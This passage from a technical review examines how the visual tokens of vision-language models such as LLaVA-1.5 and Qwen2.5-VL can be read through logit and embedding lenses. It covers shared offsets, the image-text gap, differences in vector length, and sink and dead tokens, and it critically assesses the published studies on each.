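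Noise overlapped with text mostly along one direction, while real images also overlapped strongly along others. Wang and colleagues did not test the measure Shukor and Cord used, the cosine similarity between the average image and text vectors, but the same mechanism could raise it. Shukor and Cord found that models with higher similarity did better on benchmarks and hallucinated less, and they propose similarity as a proxy for performance. However, training could raise both similarity and performance without one causing the other.

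### How a shared offset changes the top word

Narrow cones and stray commas would both follow if each visual token at a given layer were the sum of two vectors,

$$h = m + s,$$

where $m$ is common to all patches and $s$ is specific to one patch. Averaging many tokens leaves $m$ intact while the specific parts partly cancel. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are equally long and the specific parts are unrelated to $m$ and to each other. Two individual tokens then have a cosine of 0.5, but two averages over 576 tokens each have a cosine of

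$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert s\rVert^2/576} \approx 0.998 .$$

Comparing averages therefore makes the cones look narrower than they are for individual tokens. Shukor and Cord found a weaker cone effect when they took the median over pairs of tokens.

The offset affects the logit lens in a simple way. Ignoring the final normalisation, the scores for all words are

$$W_U h = W_U m + W_U s .$$

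The first term raises or lowers each word's score by an amount that is the same at every patch. Suppose $m$ gives 5 to the comma, 1 to "dog" and 0 to "sky". The specific part of a patch showing a dog adds 3 to "dog", and that of a patch showing sky adds 3 to "sky".

| Vector | Comma | "dog" | "sky" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch, $m + s$ | 5 | 4 | 0 | comma |
| Sky patch, $m + s$ | 5 | 1 | 3 | comma |
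| Dog patch, $s$ only | 0 | 3 | 0 | "dog" |
| Sky patch, $s$ only | 0 | 0 | 3 | "sky" |

Both patches decode to a comma until we subtract $m$, even though each already contains the right answer. With or without $m$, "dog" scores 3 points higher at the dog patch than at the sky patch. This helps explain why comparing the score of one preselected word across pictures can work even when the top word is useless. A closed word list would also fix this example by excluding the comma. But if $m$ gave "dog" 4 points instead of 1, the sky patch would decode to "dog" even with a closed list.

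The final normalisation complicates this. In Vicuna and most current models, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $r(h)$ and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed learned factor. With those factors folded into $W_U$, the scores become

$$\frac{W_U m + W_U s}{r(m+s)} .$$

Dividing all the scores at a patch by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the comma still has the highest score. But a long $m$ makes $r$ large, which shrinks the differences that $s$ produces and flattens the probabilities. The bonus from $m$ also varies between patches, because $r$ does. Differences in vector length therefore matter too, and the next section covers them.

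The order of removing $m$ and normalising also matters. If one removes $m$ first, normalisation scales the remainder back up to a standard size. The vector for a blank wall, whose remainder is tiny and mostly noise, could then yield a word with as much confidence as the vector for a dog.

One usually estimates $m$ by averaging over many patches. If the patches all come from one picture of a clear sky, subtracting the average removes the sky content. Averaging over many pictures avoids this, but the average still includes whatever is common in the dataset, such as people in COCO. The split into $m$ and $s$ therefore depends on the chosen images.

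The same algebra applies to CLIP. Sharma and Saxena (2026) found in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* that 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text vectors lay along one direction, the one along which the combined image and text vectors varied most. They subtracted the images' average position along this direction from each image vector, which shifts each class's score by an amount that is the same for every image. This changed 27% of CLIP and SigLIP's classifications and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting each modality's full average and rescaling the vectors raised accuracy by 2.5 points instead.

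### Too much alignment or too little

The toy case resembles the result in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, where late-layer patches decoded to punctuation and function words until the researchers removed a text-related component. The paper explains the result differently, though. It attributes hallucinations to over-alignment, arguing that training forces image vectors into the region of text vectors, where general statistical patterns of language obscure the visual detail. The more common concern is that image vectors are too far from text, and Shukor and Cord attribute hallucinations to this lack of alignment.

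To measure this, the researchers took token vectors from captions, computed their mean $\bar t$, and found the directions $k_1, \dots, k_K$ in which they vary most (their principal components). For an image vector $v$, the alignment score is the share of its displacement from the text mean that lies along these directions:

$$\frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big((v-\bar t)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i \big\rVert}{\lVert v-\bar t\rVert} .$$

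The score was high in the early to middle layers and dropped sharply when they left out the top few components. They concluded that the top components carry the language bias and removed the first $k$ of them:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v-\bar t)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i .$$

This score measures whether an image vector differs from the text mean along directions in which text also varies, but not how far it differs. An image vector can therefore be over-aligned on this score and still be far from all text.

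A three-dimensional example shows that both diagnoses can hold at once. Let the text mean be $(0, 0, 1)$, with text vectors varying only along the first axis, between $-1$ and $1$. Let the image patches be $(10, 1, 1)$ and $(10, -1, 1)$. Their displacement from the text mean lies almost entirely along the first axis, so the alignment score is 0.995. But the patches are at least ten times as far along that axis as any text vector, and the cosine between the image mean and the text mean is only 0.10. The two patches differ only on the second axis, and that difference is small compared with the offset they share.

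The removal formula sets every patch's value on the first axis to the text mean's, which makes the patches $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 1)$. Each now has a cosine of 0.71 with the text mean, so a correction meant to fix too much alignment has moved the images closer to text. In a real model, whether the images move closer depends on where their vectors lie, but the formula always gives them the text mean's coordinates on the removed directions. Better readings after the removal therefore also fit the view that images started out too far from text.

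The intervention seems to improve the models' behaviour. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, although the captions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share fell from 35.2% to 29.8% with no such loss. This is better evidence that something along these directions contributes to hallucination than Shukor and Cord's correlation. But the ablations vary only the number of components and the layer, so they don't show whether removing other large directions would work equally well.

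The researchers also trained linear classifiers to recognise 80 kinds of object from the image states, and removing the directions improved their performance at every layer. They take this as a sign that language bias masks the visual signal. But deleting directions can't add information, so the objects must have been recoverable before. The classifiers were trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes it harder to pick up small differences next to a large irrelevant component. "Overwrites" is therefore too strong a word for this result.

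The evidence on decoded words is more limited because the published comparison covers only 11 patches from four images. Models can also depend on large shared directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* found that removing the largest component in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered performance on control tasks by 65 percentage points. A correction that produces better words can therefore damage the model, so it needs to be tested on ordinary tasks.

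### Correct readings across a gap

The size of a gap is a poor guide to whether a visual token will decode correctly. In the toy case, an offset that added 100 points to every word would leave "dog" on top at the dog patch, with 103 points against 100 for the others. The patches could be arbitrarily far from text and still decode correctly. An offset causes errors when it favours some words over others, and even a short one can do that when the specific parts are small.

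The same holds for readouts that compare visual tokens with stored text states. Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine between visual tokens and their closest contextual text states at layer 16. With CLIP as the encoder, the values for LLaMA3 and Qwen2 formed two clusters, one around 0.15 to 0.2 and the other around 0.35 to 0.4. These values are low for nearest neighbours, yet LatentLens produced apt words for most tokens across models and layers. They suggest that the lower cluster may consist of background patches. If so, distance would partly reflect content within a model.

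An offset also doesn't change the differences between patches, since $(m + s_1) - (m + s_2) = s_1 - s_2$. Images and text can therefore share relative structure even when an offset separates them. For example, the difference between a dog patch and a cat patch could match the difference between "dog" and "cat" while both patches remain far from both words. The cosine between average states can't detect this, because averaging discards those differences.

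A gap makes it easy for a model to tell image positions from text positions, and models seem to use this. Hua and colleagues gave models a picture and an unrelated caption, then swapped the markers that label them. When asked what was in the image, the models still mostly described the picture. Merging image vectors completely with text vectors would remove this cue, so some separation may be useful even in a well-trained model.

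Closeness to text vectors doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, random noise often matched text as well as real images did on the standard measures, even though it contained nothing to decode.

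## The difference in length between image and text vectors

Image and text vectors differ in length as well as direction. In four adapter-based models with published measurements, the visual tokens that enter the language model are on average 6 to 66 times as long as word embeddings. Length alone doesn't change which word the logit lens ranks first. But it affects how far each layer can turn a vector, so it may help explain why visual tokens are hard to read in early layers.

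### Measured norms

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, ran 1,000 examples from three image benchmarks through LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, KimiVL and GLM-4.1V. They measured the average length (norm) of the image vectors before and after the projector and compared it with that of the text embeddings.

| Model | Before projector | After projector | Text embeddings | Ratio, after projector to text |
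|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 138 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation after the projector is 45.6, more than the mean, so some tokens must be far longer than 40. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports lengths from about 10 to 1,000 for visual tokens and about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens, using 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO.

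Much of the length comes from the vision encoder. Its layers add to a running sum without rescaling it, so vectors tend to grow with depth. The projector could shrink them, but the training loss has no term for length. Normalisation layers inside the projector don't guarantee short outputs, because learned weights can lengthen the vectors again. Three of the four projectors include such layers (LLaVA-1.5's doesn't), and one of those three, Qwen2.5-VL's, has the largest ratio.

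Some text embeddings also become longer during multimodal training. In Qwen2-VL, the markers that open and close an image have norms of 2.46 and 2.33, while no other vocabulary item has a norm much above 1. Li and colleagues interpret this as compensation for long visual tokens. The evidence for that is mixed, because the average length of text embeddings grew by about a tenth in Qwen2.5-VL but shrank slightly in Qwen2-VL.

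Krojer and colleagues found that visual vectors were longer than text vectors in all nine of their frozen pairs, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The longest visual tokens at any layer had norms of about 1,000 with OLMo, while some exceeded 100,000 with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.

Krojer and colleagues also checked whether a few extreme coordinates caused these lengths. Such coordinates would dominate every cosine similarity, so two tokens could look alike merely because they shared one huge number. For the longest visual token in each pair, the values formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution over all 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 10 to 20 with OLMo and 1,700 to 11,000 with the other two language models. The excess length is therefore spread over the whole vector, at least in these nine tokens. They didn't repeat the check on tokens of ordinary length.

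The gap can narrow inside the language model. Shukor and Cord tracked vector length through a frozen Vicuna using the median norm, which a few extreme tokens can't distort. In the models they trained on a single task, the image, video and audio vectors stayed longer than the text vectors at every layer. In their LLaVA variant, the image vectors were longer only at the beginning.

### Why length leaves the top word unchanged

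Because the final normalisation divides a hidden state by its own size, it cancels any stretch of the whole vector by a positive number $\alpha$:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\alpha h) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h).$$

Stretching a visual token to 40 times its length would not change the words that any of the three readouts returns at the same layer. The logit lens normalises the vector first, so the scores, ranking and probabilities stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Even without the normalisation, the words would keep their order. The embedding lens and LatentLens use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

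This applies only to stretching the whole vector. A long shared offset still flattens the probabilities, because normalisation doesn't change the offset's share of the vector.

Length affects measurements that average tokens before comparing them. A token of norm 400 contributes ten times as much to the average as one of norm 40. Shukor and Cord computed the cosine between average image and text states, so their result depends heavily on the longest tokens, which may not be typical.

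### Length and position in the image

Qi and colleagues argue that long visual token vectors make a model underuse information about where things are in a picture. When they randomly shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B before passing them to the language model, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.6% on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, and by less than one point on three other benchmarks. They also retrained the model with the 576 visual tokens averaged into fewer and fewer vectors. Even with a single vector per image, the largest drop was 8.5%.

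They attribute this to the way the language model encodes word order. Before attention compares a query $q$ with a key $k$, it rotates both by angles that depend on their positions. The attention score is then

$$\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\phi}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the rotated vectors and $d$ is their dimension. Qi and colleagues reason that long visual tokens would produce huge scores, so the model learns to scale those scores down and loses positional information in the process.

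Li and colleagues object that the language model normalises each hidden state before it computes queries and keys. This removes the length of a visual token before the rotation, which rules out the direct effect that Qi and colleagues describe. Image and text keys can still differ in length. *OScaR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to compress stored keys and values, found large norm differences between modalities in some multimodal models. Where normalisation comes first, such differences must come from the directions of the hidden states, because the weights that produce the keys amplify some directions more than others.

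The shuffling result also has a simpler explanation. Each patch vector can carry position information from the vision encoder, which shuffling doesn't remove. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* traces the dominant spatial signal to the encoder and finds it across many visual tokens, including background ones. Changing the order of the tokens would barely affect a model that gets positions from their content. The test is therefore weak evidence that length suppresses spatial information.

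### How length slows a change of direction

Normalisation removes differences in length from a layer's input, but the layer adds its output to the original, unnormalised vector. An update of a given size therefore changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

Suppose the state has norm $\lVert h\rVert$, and the layer adds an update of length $C$ at an angle $\phi$ to it. The update extends the state by $C\cos\phi$ along its old direction and moves it $C\sin\phi$ sideways. The angle $\theta$ between the old and new directions then follows from the ratio of the sideways part to the part along the old direction:

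$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}.$$

If $C = 1$ and $\phi = 90^\circ$, the update is perpendicular to the token's vector. In LLaVA-1.5, this update turns an average visual token by 1.4 degrees ($\tan\theta = 1/40$) and an average text token by 43 degrees ($\tan\theta = 1/1.08$). The same update would turn a visual token in KimiVL or GLM-4.1V by about 12 degrees.

The difference builds up over many layers. If $n$ sideways updates of length 1 are also at right angles to one another, the cosine between the final state and the input is

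$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + n}}.$$

After 32 layers, this formula gives 0.99 for the LLaVA-1.5 visual token and 0.19 for the text token. Treating the updates as unrelated is a fair approximation because Shukor and Cord found that the outputs of consecutive layers had a cosine close to zero. After those 32 layers, the text token would have grown to a norm of 5.8, so one more update would turn it by only about 10 degrees. The formula therefore predicts the largest contrast between image and text in the first few layers.

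These numbers depend on two assumptions that Li and colleagues state: within a layer, updates have the same length at image and text positions, and they make the same average angle with the state. Normalisation makes the update independent of the state's length, but states that point in different directions can still receive updates of different sizes. The value $C = 1$ is only illustrative, and real updates vary from layer to layer.

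Li and colleagues also argue that unequal turning drives related image and text states apart. They assume that the turns go in random directions, in which case the expected cosine between an image state and a text state shrinks at each layer by the factor

$$\gamma = \cos\theta_{\text{image}}\,\cos\theta_{\text{text}}.$$

They prove that $\gamma$ is largest when the two angles are equal, if the product of their tangents is fixed. But shortening visual tokens to the length of text, their proposed remedy, changes that product. In the LLaVA-1.5 example, $\gamma$ falls from 0.73 to 0.54 after shortening, so under their own assumptions the remedy would make similarity decay faster. The weak point is probably the assumption that turns are random, since training favours useful updates. The formula supports the claim that long visual tokens turn more slowly, but it doesn't follow that this weakens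 the match between images and text.

### Measured drift from the input direction

Visual tokens change direction more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens in most models. Li and colleagues found that the cosine between a token's states after consecutive layers was higher for images than for text in all four models in the table. The difference was smaller in KimiVL and GLM-4.1V, whose visual token vectors are shorter. Shukor and Cord found the same difference in frozen models, where text tokens changed most in the first layers, as the formula predicts.

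Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states and its input vector. In their frozen pairs, the similarity for text had often fallen below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. In the released Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the similarity for visual tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10, so they ended up pointing in a direction almost unrelated to their original one. For text in that model, the similarity was already 0.15 early on and stayed low. The slow drift of visual tokens in the frozen pairs therefore isn't a fixed property of vision-language models.

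A cosine of 0.8 is also a bigger change than it may sound. It is a turn of 37 degrees, which makes the new sideways part three-quarters as long as the part along the old direction. That is easily enough for a different word to rank first.

A shared offset can hide even larger changes. Suppose that the component common to all patches is three times as long as the patch-specific one and at right angles to it. If the layers replaced the patch-specific part with a completely unrelated vector of the same length and left the common part alone, the cosine between the old and new states would still be

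$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9.$$

The published drift figures compare whole vectors, so they can't show how much of the content specific to a patch has changed.

### Harmful inertia or little need for change

Li and colleagues regard the slow drift as a defect. They say a "representational inertia" keeps visual tokens from adapting to the text, so attention has trouble finding the relevant part of the image. Krojer and colleagues think the tokens change slowly because they need little adaptation. The encoder has already combined information from different patches, and the projector's outputs resemble text states from the middle layers more than raw word embeddings. On this view, a word embedding has to change more than a visual token because it starts without any context.

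The correlation between length and drift across four models can't show whether length causes the difference in drift, because the models also differ in their encoders, training data and language models. Another model, Ovis 2.5, doesn't fit the pattern. It builds its visual tokens from a learned visual vocabulary whose entries have an average norm of 64, compared with 1.38 for its text embeddings. With $C = 1$ and a sideways update, its visual tokens should turn by 0.9 degrees and its text tokens by 36, but Li and colleagues found nearly the same update rates for both.

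The norm of 64 is for single vocabulary entries, and Ovis mixes several entries to make each visual token. A mixture of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors in it, so the real inputs may have norms well below 64, but they are unlikely to be as short as text vectors. An equal mixture of 100 unrelated entries would still have a norm of 6.4 and should turn by only about 9 degrees. At least one of the formula's two assumptions therefore seems to fail in Ovis, most likely the one about equal update lengths. Li and colleagues suggest that building tokens from a vocabulary may itself prevent the inertia, but they don't test this.

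Both accounts could be partly right. Length can slow a vector's change in direction, and this can be harmless if the visual token already holds the information that later text positions need. It might even help in a frozen language model, whose layers learned to convert each word into a prediction of the next one. Those updates make little sense for an image patch, and a long vector would change direction less in response to them. This is speculation, but it would explain why training a projector for a frozen model doesn't remove the excess length.

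### Training with shorter visual tokens

Changing the length directly is a better test than comparing finished models. Li and colleagues trained models with the LLaVA-1.5 design, a SigLIP encoder, and either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. In one version, they added a normalisation layer after the projector and set its initial scale so that visual tokens had the same average norm as text embeddings. They trained the models first on 558,000 image-caption pairs and then on a set of instructions, with all parts trainable in the second stage.

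The added layer brought the lengths of image and text states close together throughout the network, and the visual tokens changed direction faster. Length therefore contributes to the slow change in direction in models of this kind, whether or not it does in Ovis.

With Llama, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen, the same change lowered two of the five scores below. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the tiny initial scale, which also shrinks the gradient that reaches the projector and the encoder. When they multiplied the gradient by the inverse of the scale to correct for this, all five Qwen scores were above the baseline.

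| Image benchmark | Llama, baseline | Llama, norms aligned | Qwen, baseline | Qwen, norms aligned | Qwen, aligned with corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 71.4 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 77.7 |
| MM-Star | 37.7 | 41.2 | 50.3 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| POPE | 88.1 | 88.9 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 42.9 | 47.3 | 56.7 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| OCRBench | 40.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 |

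The gradient explanation is incomplete. The initial scale is the target norm divided by the square root of the vector's dimension, or about 0.020 for Llama and 0.013 for Qwen, so Llama's gradients shrink almost as much as Qwen's. Yet Llama did well without the correction, and adding it lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.3. All runs used the same random seed, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

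Llama's largest gain was on MMLU, a text-only set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, where its score rose from 45.2 to 53.2. The added layer processes only visual tokens, so it can't directly affect a text-only question. The gain must come from how the language model's weights changed during training, perhaps because shorter visual tokens disturbed them less. The same cause could explain some of the improvement on the seven image benchmarks, which averaged 2.7 points. The better scores are therefore not clear evidence that slow-turning visual tokens were the problem.

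Li and colleagues also show attention maps with and without the added layer. Adding the layer moves the concentration of attention from the text away from the bottom of the image and onto the regions relevant to the question. This fits their account, but they show maps for only a few questions.

Training didn't completely equalise the update rates of image and text tokens. As the added layer's scale grew, the rate at which visual tokens turned fell somewhat and then levelled off. Li and colleagues concede that identical rates may not be optimal, which moves them a little closer to the view that visual tokens need less change than words. However, the final scale isn't good evidence of a preferred length, because it stayed close to wherever it started. In the Llama model it rose from about 0.02 to 0.04 during the first training stage, and when Li and colleagues started it at 1 instead, it fell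 only to 0.96.

Qi and colleagues also shortened visual tokens, by normalising the encoder's outputs to match text, and added features from the encoder's intermediate layers. They report better spatial reasoning on standard benchmarks and on 3,000 synthetic questions about coloured shapes. They explain the improvement through attention scores, which is doubtful, but each layer also changes shorter visual tokens relatively more, and this could help with spatial questions.

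No published study seems to have measured whether norm alignment makes visual tokens easier to decode. Li and colleagues examined benchmark scores, norms, update rates and attention, but didn't apply the logit lens. Faster turning could bring visual tokens into the unembedding's coordinates at an earlier layer, but it could also move them sooner towards predicting the next word, which would make the lens's readings worse. Applying the lens at every layer to two models that differ only in the added normalisation would distinguish these possibilities.

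The nine frozen pairs are the closest thing to such a comparison. The OLMo pairs had by far the lowest maximum norms and the best late-layer scores with the logit lens, as we would expect if the length of visual tokens made them unreadable. But OLMo's visual tokens also tended to match word embeddings better at the input, before any layer could change their direction, so length can't be the whole explanation. LatentLens also worked well on all nine pairs, including those with norms above 100,000.

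## Whether visual tokens match word embeddings at the input

Applied straight after the projector, the embedding lens tests whether visual tokens match words before the language model has computed anything. For a visual token $p$, it returns the vocabulary items $j$ with the highest values of

$$\cos(p, e_j) = \frac{p\cdot e_j}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert},$$

where $e_j$ is row $j$ of the embedding matrix $W_E$.

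A match between a visual token and a word embedding may partly result from training on language, since CLIP learned from captions and the projector learned from the language model's errors on captions. The test therefore shows whether the encoder and projector together produce something word-like, not whether pictures are word-like in themselves. A failed match is harder to interpret, because the information may lie in a direction where there is no word embedding.

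### Visual tokens as soft prompts

The early evidence was mostly negative. In *ClipCap*, Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021) built a captioning system from CLIP and the language model GPT-2. A small mapping network turned CLIP's single vector for a picture into ten vectors, which GPT-2 received before the caption. The researchers then looked up the closest word to each vector by cosine similarity. When they trained GPT-2 along with the mapping network, some of the closest words fitted the picture, such as "motorcycle". When they kept GPT-2 fixed, the words were essentially unreadable, and many of the vectors were the same for different pictures. They suggest that the vectors then also have to steer GPT-2 towards writing captions, and that this steering is the same for every picture.

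The unreadable vectors still produced good captions. On COCO, the version with a fixed GPT-2 scored 113 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, and the version with a trained GPT-2 scored 108. On Conceptual Captions, a more varied dataset, the fixed version did worse (72 against 87). But the two versions also had different mapping networks. The fixed version's network used attention and received learned constants, which make it easy to output the same vector for every picture. The evidence on readability comes from only a handful of example images.

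A year later, Merullo and colleagues described the outputs of their linear map as soft prompts, which they define partly by the fact that the vectors match no vocabulary item. The term comes from work on adapting language models to text tasks by training a few input vectors instead of writing a prompt in words. Their main result, that GPT-J could caption images from the map's outputs, is compatible with either outcome of a nearest-word test. A linear map can keep pictures of dogs closer to pictures of wolves than to pictures of cars and still put all of them far from any word embedding.

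Soft prompts for text tasks sometimes have sensible nearest words, though Krojer and colleagues note that these tend to be generic and only broadly related to the task. They cite Bailey and colleagues' *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023) as a challenge to treating soft prompts as word-like units. That paper is about soft prompts in general, so it is only indirect evidence about images. Krojer and colleagues first assumed that visual tokens had no meaningful nearest words, and they write that they should have tested this on several models from the first day.

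### Object labels before the first layer

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports a more positive result. The researchers applied the embedding lens to COCO photographs in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in models from the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families. They counted an object's label as found if it was among the five closest words of any visual token in the image. For $N$ labels $t_n$, the score at layer $\ell$ is

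$$A^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,t_n \in \bigcup_{i} \mathrm{Top5}(h_i^{\ell})\Big],$$

where $i$ runs over the visual tokens of the image that $t_n$ belongs to.

The embedding lens recovered more labels than the logit lens in the shallow and middle layers of these models. The researchers conclude that much of the object-level meaning is present before the language model processes the image. The labels found at the input support this. The embedding lens's lead is weaker evidence, because the embedding lens should do best near the input and the logit lens near the output, even if the amount of information is the same in every layer.

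The any-token rule is also lenient. In LLaVA-1.5, the 576 visual tokens return five words each, or 2,880 in total. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 items, so if those words were random, a given label would appear in about 9% of images.

The researchers also made a stricter count, apparently on LLaVA-1.5-7B, their main model. They checked how often the embedding lens returned an object's label for visual tokens inside that object's bounding box. At the input, it did so for about 2% of these tokens. The share rose quickly over the first few layers and levelled off at around 10% after the seventh. Five random words per token would include the label 0.016% of the time, so 2% is more than 100 times chance. As with the closed word lists, though, some of these matches could come from a tendency to return common labels such as "person" whatever the image shows.

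A low share of successful tokens can go with a high score on the any-token rule. If an object covers 100 patches and each independently has a 2% chance of returning the label, at least one will do so in

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

of cases. Neighbouring patches probably succeed and fail together, which would lower this figure. But the calculation shows why "the label is recoverable from the input" and "almost no visual token matches its label" can both be true of one model.

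### Sink, dead and alive tokens

The same researchers noticed that many visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 hardly differ from one image to the next. To find them, they grouped an anchor token with every token in the same image whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.9. The largest group held around 30% of an image's tokens, more than the next four groups together. Its average vector was almost the same across images, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 gave similar results.

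They then divided the visual tokens into three classes.

*Sink tokens* attract a lot of attention in some part of the network although they carry little content. The researchers identified some of them inside CLIP by their norm, which is above 75 in its last layer. Across 1,000 images, the average vectors of these tokens had cosines above 0.99 with one another. Other visual tokens become sinks only after the second layer of the language model, where one of two particular coordinates grows to more than 20 times the vector's root-mean-square value. The marker that opens every text is large in the same two coordinates. The visual tokens that become sinks in the language model were already nearly identical across images at the input. The nearest vocabulary items for the two kinds of sink were the meaningless fragments "igh" and "jav".

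*Dead tokens* make up the large repetitive group. Their nearest words are mostly punctuation and pieces of syllables, and the tokens get less than 8% of the attention at every layer. They become a distinct group at around layer 21 of CLIP's 24 layers.

*Alive tokens* are the rest, about 60% of the total (roughly 350 of the 576). In a two-dimensional map of the embedding space, they lie close to the centres of the text clusters.

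The 60% is the share of visual tokens left after the researchers remove the sink and dead tokens, so a token can count as alive without having an apt nearest word. Most tokens on objects evidently don't have one at the input. The researchers describe alive tokens as the sole carriers of image-specific meaning, but most of that meaning must be in a form that the embedding lens doesn't return as a label.

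The similarity figures also don't prove that the dead tokens are empty. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 can differ by a perpendicular component almost half as long as the part they share. That component could contain a patch-specific signal, which averaging over a group would hide. Deleting these tokens doesn't lower LLaVA-1.5's scores, which is better evidence that they are empty.

LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same encoder, shows almost the same groups as the 7-billion-parameter version. But the researchers found no such repetitive groups in the newer Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, and they suggest that more recent encoders produce more varied tokens. The 60% figure therefore reflects LLaVA-1.5 and probably its encoder, CLIP. Krojer and colleagues saw something similar in their own models, where visual tokens without apt words often shared the same nearest words and often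 came from the background.

### An object inside a single patch

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* tests how much one visual token can hold, using 70 images in which an object or a short piece of text fits inside one patch. Thirty show objects, 20 show characters on plain padding, and 20 show characters on a background of a different colour from the padding. For each image, a model had to say what the thing was, what colour it was and how many there were.

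The model recognised six objects, and for five of them it also got the colour and number right. It could read "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack", but did much worse on strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. When an object and its background were different colours, the model often got the object's colour wrong and tended to name the background colour instead. For example, it called a digit 9 green, even after the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but its answer changed when they changed the background colour.

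The researchers conclude that one token can combine several attributes and that alive tokens need little or no further translation before the language model can use them. The first claim is plausible, though it rests on only six recognised objects in a set of 30 images. The second doesn't follow, because the model answers only after every layer has run, so its answers can't show that the information was in word-like form at the input. The test also doesn't isolate a single token, because CLIP can spread information about the object to the blank patches around it.

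The result with text has two possible explanations. A visual token may be able to convey only about one vocabulary item, in which case "Jack" fits and "gb" doesn't. Or the result may depend on how familiar the string is, since "Jack" must have appeared in many of CLIP's training images, while "tT" is an odd string for any reader.

The digit is a more informative case because the model answered "green" even though the embedding lens found no word related to green at the digit's position in any layer. The information about colour must have come from other positions, or from the digit's own token in a form the lens can't detect.

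### Apt words instead of exact labels

Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the embedding lens on random patches for their nine frozen pairs. GPT-5 applied the same loose standard as for the logit lens, accepting a colour, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. The results depended mostly on the language model.

| Study and models | What counts as a success | Share of visual tokens |
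|---|---|---|
| *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, LLaVA-1.5 | The lens returns the object's own label, for tokens inside its box | About 2% at the input, about 10% after layer 7 |
| *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, LLaVA-1.5 | The token is neither sink nor dead | About 60% |
| Krojer and colleagues, OLMo pairs | GPT-5 accepts one of five words | 34 to 62% |
| Krojer and colleagues, LLaMA3 pairs | GPT-5 accepts one of five words | 20 to 50% |
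| Krojer and colleagues, Qwen2 pairs | GPT-5 accepts one of five words | Under 20% |

The figures from the judge cover all the layers that Krojer and colleagues tested, from the input onward.

Most of the difference between the 2% and the 62% probably comes from the scoring. A patch of brown fur whose closest word is "hairy" fails the label test but passes with the judge. LLaVA-1.5-7B appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Krojer and colleagues report that the embedding lens typically averaged between 11 and 35% on released models, while the share of exact labels levelled off near 10%. The two studies' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are therefore not far apart.

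The any-token rule measures whether the picture's content is available in word form somewhere at the input, while judging a random sample of patches measures whether visual tokens are generally word-like. If one patch of each dog returned "dog" and all the others returned fragments, a model would score perfectly on the any-token rule and almost zero with a strict judge. The random sample is closer to what people usually mean when they say that images live in the vocabulary space. By that measure, visual tokens are often word-like in OLMo, sometimes in LLaMA3 and rarely in Qwen2.

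Krojer and colleagues published a random sample that illustrates the quality of the matches. At the input of OLMo with SigLIP, one patch matched "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", while LatentLens returned descriptions of a frizzy tail and an animal's paws. Another patch in the same model matched "218" and "Education". In LLaMA3 with CLIP, a patch matched "planted", "opies" and "avou", while LatentLens returned phrases about tables.

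In OLMo with CLIP, visual tokens are far from even the words that fit them. The cosine between a visual token and its closest words was around 0.07 to 0.15. If OLMo's roughly 50,000 word embeddings pointed in random directions in their 4,096 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated vector would have a cosine of about 0.07. The weakest matches are therefore no closer than chance would produce, and the strongest have only about twice that cosine. Still, many of the closest words fit, which is good evidence that these small similarities carry information.

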